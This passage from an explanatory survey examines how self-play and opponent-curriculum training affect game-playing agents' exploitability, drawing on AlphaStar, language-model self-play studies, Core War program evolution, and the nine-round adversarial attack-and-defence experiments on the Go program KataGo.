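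An agent trained without human games was weaker than StarCraft II's built-in "very easy" opponent, which was rated 418. Vinyals and colleagues report only the agent's average strength for this experiment, not how it did against its toughest opponent.

They explain why human data matters with the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more games, so trial and error will steer it back to ground units. Playing against its past versions won't prepare it for good air attacks if none of them made any. The agents in the shared kitchens had the same problem when none of their training partners ever served soup. Imitating people also reduces the mismatch directly, because AlphaStar would later face human strategies.

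During the 44 days of training, the full league's main agents beat a growing share of the held-out agents, which followed the 17 hand-picked strategies. This is useful evidence, but the held-out agents came from the same training code and followed human strategies, which the main agents had also practised.

### Matches against people

In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professional players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. This version played only one race on one map, was not limited to a camera view, and had looser limits on how often it could act than the final version. TLO was not playing the race he uses professionally. A prototype that was limited to a camera view then lost another game to MaNa.

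The final version of AlphaStar had to move a camera around the map and had a stricter limit on its actions. In 2019 it played 30 games with each race on Battle.net, the game's official online service, and won 61 of the 90. It was rated above 99.8% of ranked players, while the version trained only to imitate human players was rated above 84%.

These matches tested whether the agents could beat people who had taken no part in training and who used many different strategies, but not how they would fare against someone who had studied AlphaStar for weaknesses. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, and the team stopped an earlier round of testing after 50 games because the anonymity had failed. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play. After the final version's success, MaNa said, "I can still spot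 some of the system's weaknesses".

A more recent project gave its opponents more chances to learn. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 1,147 rated games against 173 accounts in an online strategy game, or nearly seven per account on average. The researchers kept recording games against the two highest-rated human players until September 2026. From the games against people, they estimate that their agent would win 68% of games against an opponent rated 109 and half against one rated 132. An average over all games could hide a weakness that a regular opponent discovered late, so a better test would compare each regular opponent's early and later results.

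### Fresh adversaries and the sampling rule

In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) tested AlphaStar's sampling rule with new adversaries. Their simple fighting game has the same kind of cycles as StarCraft II but runs on a single workstation. One set of agents trained against past checkpoints, which were drawn more often if the learner tended to lose to them. Two other sets used self-play with PPO and an entropy bonus, a method that did well in the board games of the previous section. A fourth set used self-play with a pull towards an average of the agent's recent network weights.

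McDonald and colleagues trained five agents with each method and had them play one another, with 2,400 games for each pair of methods. The agents trained with AlphaStar's rule outperformed all the others. The researchers then froze every agent and trained three new adversaries against each one. The adversaries did not do significantly better or worse against agents trained with AlphaStar's rule than against the PPO agents.

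The fourth method's agents beat both kinds of PPO agent, but they were also the agents that the new adversaries exploited most consistently. This is even clearer evidence that an agent's head-to-head results can be a poor guide to its exploitability.

With only five training runs per method, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for AlphaStar's rule. McDonald and colleagues also tuned the methods only lightly and included no exploiters, so they did not test the full league. Their results suggest that the sampling rule alone may not make an agent harder to exploit.

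The fighting game also has a move that is hard to discover, because the player has to hold the attack button for 15 consecutive steps and then release it while moving forwards or backwards. A player acting at random has about a 0.001% chance of doing this on each attempt. One PPO method learned the move but soon dropped it, and the others hardly used it. A pool of past checkpoints therefore gave learners almost no practice against the move.

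Some designers add outside opponents to fill such gaps. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 75% of a racing agent's opponents are its own past checkpoints. The rest come from a fixed set of 20 separately trained policies, including four that learned to drive fast laps without accounting for other racers.

### Language models that play against themselves

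Reinforcement learning can also train language models on games. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to play a poker game with three cards. They compared self-play with training against one of three fixed opponents: a program that made random legal moves, the model Mistral-Small-3, or the model Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. None of the runs used stored earlier versions of the model as opponents.

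Training against an opponent that moved at random failed completely. The model earned a positive reward only if it finished a game without making an illegal move, which it seldom did. The other fixed opponents sometimes made illegal moves, which gave the model some early wins.

The learner won none of its games against Gemini at step 16 of training, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. At each of these points, the self-play model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of its games against its version from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that the opponent kept pace with the learner. It did, but a model that had stopped improving, or was cycling among strategies without getting better overall, would also win about half of these games.

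The self-play model then scored 40% on mathematics benchmarks and 45% on general reasoning, 5 and 3 percentage points higher than the model trained against Gemini. Liu and colleagues suggest that fixed opponents encourage a learner to exploit one strategy instead of reasoning more generally. However, solving mathematics problems is a different test from playing an unfamiliar opponent.

In another experiment, they did test the model against an unfamiliar player, Gemini 2.0 Flash. They first trained it through self-play on three games (noughts and crosses, three-card poker and a trading game). For comparison, they trained another copy to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model.

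| Games in the test | Before training | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three training games | 18.2% | 39.1% | 47.1% |
| Larger versions of the same games | 11.0% | 18.4% | 36.1% |

The self-play model did best against an opponent it hadn't trained with, even when the games were also new. But the result covers only one such opponent, and some of the improvement may have come from making fewer illegal moves. The table also doesn't include a model trained against its own past versions, so it can't show whether a league would do better than plain self-play.

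### Programs that have to beat all their predecessors

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) did use stored opponents, and tested the results on programs written by people. It used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. The last program still running wins.

In each round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini writes and edits programs, and an evolutionary algorithm keeps the ones that fight best. The winner joins the list of opponents for the next round. This is evolutionary search rather than reinforcement learning, and the language model doesn't change. The schedule is still close to an opponent curriculum because each new program has to beat earlier winners.

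First, Kumar and colleagues evolved programs against a single opponent, with a separate run for each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the evolved programs could beat or tie 96.3% of the human-written ones, but the average evolved program beat or tied only 27.9%, because most had specialized against their own training opponent.

The researchers then ran 96 longer experiments, each starting from a different human-written program. They varied how many previous winners a new program had to fight, from only the latest to as many as ten. After each round, they tested the new program one-on-one against 317 human-written programs. The average share of these that the new programs beat or tied rose over the rounds, however many previous winners they had fought in training. One program, which the paper selected as a strong example, reached 84.5%.

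When programs had to fight ten previous winners instead of one, there were 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles among them. But programs became more general even when they fought only the latest winner. That may be partly because each round's search started from all the earlier winners, so useful code could survive even when it was no longer needed to beat the current opponent.

The human-written programs are a much more independent test than the related agents in many of the earlier studies. It is less clear that the changing opponents caused the improvement, because programs from later rounds were also the product of more search. Kumar and colleagues report no comparison in which the algorithm spent the same total effort on the first opponent alone. Hours of practice were a similar confound for the merging drivers.

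The training battles also differed from those in most opponent curricula because a new program fought all its chosen predecessors at once in the same memory, where the predecessors could also destroy one another. At every step, the simulator divided points among the surviving programs. The new program's score was therefore not the average over separate matches that the guarantee for opponent mixtures requires.

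### Language models and unfamiliar opponents

There is very little evidence on whether training a language model against stored earlier versions of itself prepares it for unfamiliar opponents. Related studies usually test something else or use different opponents. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026), for example, compares ways of choosing opponents within a pool of language models, but evaluates them on mathematics problems. *From Player to Master* (2026) has a more suitable test, in which held-out opponents share the general aims of the training opponents but reveal their behaviour at different moments. However, its training opponents are scripted strategies rather than earlier versions of the learner.

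In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested language models against several opponents in a repeated game of hide-and-seek. In each round, the seeker and the hider each choose one of two actions. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse.

Some of the scripted opponents in this game form a hierarchy. The lowest level learns how often the other player chooses each action, and each higher level models a learner from a lower level. Another opponent repeats an action after a win and switches after a loss. The table shows the average scores, over 50 rounds, of a language model trained with reinforcement learning.

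| Opponent | Score as seeker | Score as hider |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats after a win, switches after a loss | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| Level 2 of the hierarchy | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |

The model won 88% of rounds as seeker against the simple rule, but only about a third as hider against GPT-5.4. In this game, a player who chooses each action at random with equal probability averages zero against any opponent, so the trained model did worse against GPT-5.4 than it would have done by playing that way. Xie and colleagues didn't have matching results for the model before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the training caused this weakness or only failed to remove it.

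## Go: nine rounds of attack and defence

Some of the robots and fighting-game agents in earlier sections faced new adversaries trained to beat them. The most thorough test of this kind comes from the board game Go, where researchers attacked a superhuman program, trained it to resist the attack, and repeated this for nine rounds. The last version still lost many games to variations of the same attack.

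### Winning by falling over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated humanoids that had trained against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for less than 3% as many steps as the runner had trained. The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the ordinary one. It never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

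The runner seems to have fallen because of what it observed. When Gleave and colleagues replaced its view of the blocker's position with a fixed value, the runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, although it did worse than before against the ordinary blocker. Unfamiliar behaviour alone wasn't enough to defeat it, since blockers that moved randomly or stayed still won less than 1% of games.

Training against the adversary cut its win rate to about 10%. However, a runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker, and one trained against both still did somewhat worse against the ordinary blocker than before. New adversaries then beat the retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original, but they had to use a different method, lying in the runner's path and tripping it. Gleave and colleagues took this change of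 method as a sign that repeated retraining might protect against a range of attacks.

### The cyclic attack on KataGo

These humanoids were far less skilled than humans, so more skilled agents might not have shared their weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, and more search steps make it stronger. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, became the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game,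 with a head start of two stones, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026).

Training against opponents of increasing strength seems able to help an attacker as much as a defender. Wang and colleagues' adversary started from random weights and would have lost every game against the full KataGo program, so they first trained it against earlier KataGo checkpoints. As its win rate rose, they gave it stronger opponents, using later checkpoints and more search. The adversary could also query KataGo's network during its own search to predict KataGo's replies.

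The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary, which discovered what they call the cyclic attack:

1. The adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a closed loop.
3. The adversary surrounds the loop from outside and captures all of it.

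KataGo has many chances to save the loop, for example by capturing the small group inside it. But according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo still rates itself the likely winner many moves after its position has become hopeless.

At 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human, but the adversary won 97% of games against it. The adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo searched 10 million steps per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attack also worked on other Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out by hand.

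The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so the three form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. This cycle includes a superhuman program, although Czarnecki and colleagues expected cycles to become rarer as play improves.

A win rate of 97% also gives a lower bound on exploitability. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and suppose each player takes each colour equally often. Equilibrium play then guarantees an average of 0.5, and KataGo scored only 0.03, so

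$$\text{exploitability} \ge 0.5 - 0.03 = 0.47$$

The maximum possible value is 0.5.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, offers an explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Closed loops are very rare in self-play, so the network judges them by patterns that work for ordinary groups but fail for loops. People can also find loops confusing at first, but they usually understand them after a few examples.

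### Nine rounds of retraining

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the weakness by training the defender against repeated attacks. They started with Wang and colleagues' adversary and the KataGo network it had beaten. In each round, they trained the defender until its win rate against the newest adversary stopped rising, then froze the defender and trained the adversary to beat it.

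The defender played 18% of its training games against the frozen adversary and the remaining 82% against itself, to preserve its general skill. It learned from both players' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary, so the adversary games supplied about a tenth of its data:

$$\frac{18}{18 + 2 \times 82} \approx 0.10$$

The newest adversary was the only adversary in the opponent mixture, which makes the procedure close to iterated best response. But the defender's training data still included games from all the earlier rounds, and the defender didn't forget how to beat the earlier adversaries.

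At 256 search steps per move, each defender soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it trained with. It remained vulnerable with very little search, and it rarely reached a perfect record even with more. Each new adversary could usually beat the earlier defenders as well as the newest one, so the rounds didn't cycle as iterated best response does in rock-paper-scissors. Both sides kept improving against their predecessors, and a table of every defender against every adversary would appear to show steady progress.

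### Attacks on the final defender

The researchers stopped after training the ninth adversary against the ninth defender. They also trained two separate adversaries to attack the final defender without access to any earlier defenders. One started from an early checkpoint of the 2022 adversary, saved before it learned the cyclic attack, and the other from the finished version.

The table shows how often each adversary beat the final defender. The adversaries always used 600 search steps per move.

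| Adversary | Training compute, as a share of the defender's | Defender uses 512 steps | Defender uses 4,096 steps | Defender uses 65,536 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth round | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Separate, from early checkpoint | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Separate, from finished 2022 adversary | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

The defender failed by two of the standards that Tseng and colleagues used. A human amateur could avoid the mistakes that lost these games, and the defender needed more search to beat this adversary than to beat a copy of itself, although the adversary plays Go badly. The adversary's 42% win rate doesn't by itself show that the defender is exploitable, because an equally good opponent would win half the games.

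At 4,096 steps, the adversary's 59% win rate implies an exploitability of at least 0.09, compared with 0.47 for the original network. The defence made the known attacks less effective, but a better attacker could raise that lower bound again.

Extra search almost completely stopped the two separate adversaries, but it is hard to predict whether it would stop others like them. The 2022 adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor) before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search. The ninth-round adversary trained against defenders using at most 512 search steps, but still won often when they used 65,536.

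The compute percentages understate the compute used by these attacks relative to the defence, because the defender's total includes KataGo's original training, which accounts for 77% of it. The nine rounds of defence, including the eight adversaries they needed after the original one, took about 4,400 GPU-days. The adversary listed at 5% took 1,401 GPU-days, about a third as many.

Retraining also seems to have made the defender weaker at ordinary Go. The original network beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 search steps. Training against the adversaries may not be the only cause, since Tseng and colleagues also simplified KataGo's usual self-play, for example by leaving out handicap games and using only one set of scoring rules.

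### Old attacks were cheap to fix

Training the nine defenders took 282 GPU-days in total, and training the nine adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as many. Once an attack was known, the defender could learn to stop it in 8 to 85 GPU-days, but finding the next attack took at least 238.

The attacks were all very similar. Every adversary in the nine rounds used a closed loop, as did the two separate ones. They differed in details such as the size and shape of the group inside the loop. The second adversary built a very large inner group, while the ninth tended to build a small diamond. One of the separate adversaries left many of its own stones open to immediate capture, and the other began by passing for several moves.

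A person who understands the trick can deal with all the loops in the nine rounds in much the same way, by capturing the inner group in time. The defender learned to stop each version it had practised against, but this didn't reliably help it stop the next. Agents in the shared kitchens failed when none of their training partners played a certain role, whereas the Go defender had seen thousands of closed loops and still failed when it met a slightly different one.

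Each adversary started training from the previous one, which encourages small changes to an attack that already works and may have limited the adversaries' variety. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries also did poorly against their targets at 16 or more search steps, so the next defender may have had little to learn from them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a robust program, but this would require a much more efficient way to find them. They also suggest letting a program keep learning while someone attacks it, so that the attacker no longer has a fixed target.

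### Hand-made positions and a different network

Two other defences did no better. KataGo's developer started well under 1% of self-play games from hand-made positions containing loops. This stopped the 2022 adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained a new one that won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 search steps. They also built a Go program around a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to test whether KataGo's convolutional network caused the weakness. A retrained version of the 2022 adversary won 78% of games against it at the same number of search steps.

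The hand-made positions also show that fixing one attack can leave room for another. Against the December 2023 network, Tseng and colleagues found an attack that didn't use a loop. The adversary set up a position where KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 search steps, and a cyclic adversary won 65% at 4,096. The developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training, and against the May 2024 network their win rates fell to 0% and 3%. The new cyclic adversary that beat that network was trained from an older adversary and needed only 293 more GPU-days.

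### Larger populations against fresh adversaries

Tseng and colleagues' defender met only one new adversary per round. Training against many opponents at once might work better. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested this idea in two much simpler games.

They trained an agent against a population of opponents that differed only in their random seeds. The agent and its opponents took turns learning, and each opponent received as many training steps as the agent. Then they froze the agent and trained fresh adversaries against it for up to twice as long as the agent had trained. For each population size, they attacked five agents with three adversaries each.

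The first game was a version of laser tag in which players lose a point when tagged. Lanctot and colleagues' hierarchy had reduced overfitting in laser tag. Self-play agents trained for 25 million steps, and an adversary needed fewer than 15 million on average to start beating them. Against agents trained with a population of 80, an adversary needed almost twice as many steps. The benefit grew with population size, although the results were noisy and later additions helped less.

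Training 80 opponents as well as the agent takes 81 times as many steps, or about 2 billion in total, but delayed a successful attack by less than 15 million steps. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra training may be acceptable if the defender can limit how often outsiders play the agent, since an attacker might then never get enough practice.

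Adversaries trained against self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps, so by the end of the longest attacks they did less well than those facing population-trained agents. This decline is better evidence of unstable adversary training than of robust self-play agents, because an attacker can save its best checkpoint and stop there.

The second game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, and only one player knows which is the real target. The other has to work it out from the first player's movements. Training against a population of two opponents made the uninformed player much more robust than self-play did, and populations of 4, 8 and 16 gave no clear further improvement. A new adversary had to train for at least as many steps as the agent had before it gained an advantage, and the advantage was still small after twice as many. Czempin and Gleave suggest that two opponents were enough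 because the game has only a handful of broad strategies.

Simple Push was also hard to attack until the researchers added a message channel that had no effect on the game. An adversary could use the messages to confuse an imperfect player, though a perfect one would ignore them. Like the runner that did better when it couldn't see the adversary, these agents could be attacked through information they didn't need.

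These results offer limited support for using a population in Go. The number of opponents needed probably depends on how many different strategies a game allows, and Go has far more than Simple Push. Training a population would also take a lot of compute. The nine Go adversaries averaged about 570 GPU-days each, so 80 would take about 45,000, twice as much as training the original KataGo network. This is a rough estimate, because a population could share some of its training.

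A smaller population with more varied attacks might do better than 80 opponents that differ only by seed. AlphaStar's exploiters and response oracles both search for opponents that expose new weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues call population methods promising but didn't test one. AlphaStar's sampling rule gave no clear protection from fresh adversaries in the fighting-game experiment, which is some reason for caution.

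### Newer KataGo networks

KataGo has continued to train on hand-made positions. In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says it now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the loop positions it used to get wrong, but he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved". A race between two groups to capture each other can depend on the number of empty points around each group, which of those points they share, the size of their enclosed spaces, and whether other groups are involved. Because these factors can combine in so many ways, Wu expects some large loop with an unusual arrangement will still fool the network.

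In summer 2026 KataGo released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play at about the same speed and fewer misjudgements in complicated fights. Nobody seems to have published an attack on these networks yet. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained lost 78% of its games, but the new networks may lose at a very different rate, because that transformer was much weaker and hadn't practised on hand-made loop positions. Its losses show that switching to a transformer doesn't remove the weakness by itself. Stronger play in ordinary games doesn't establish robustness either, since KataGo was already superhuman when the first cyclic adversary beat it. A proper test would train a new adversary against a frozen copy of one of the new networks, with at least as much compute as the earlier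 attacks used.
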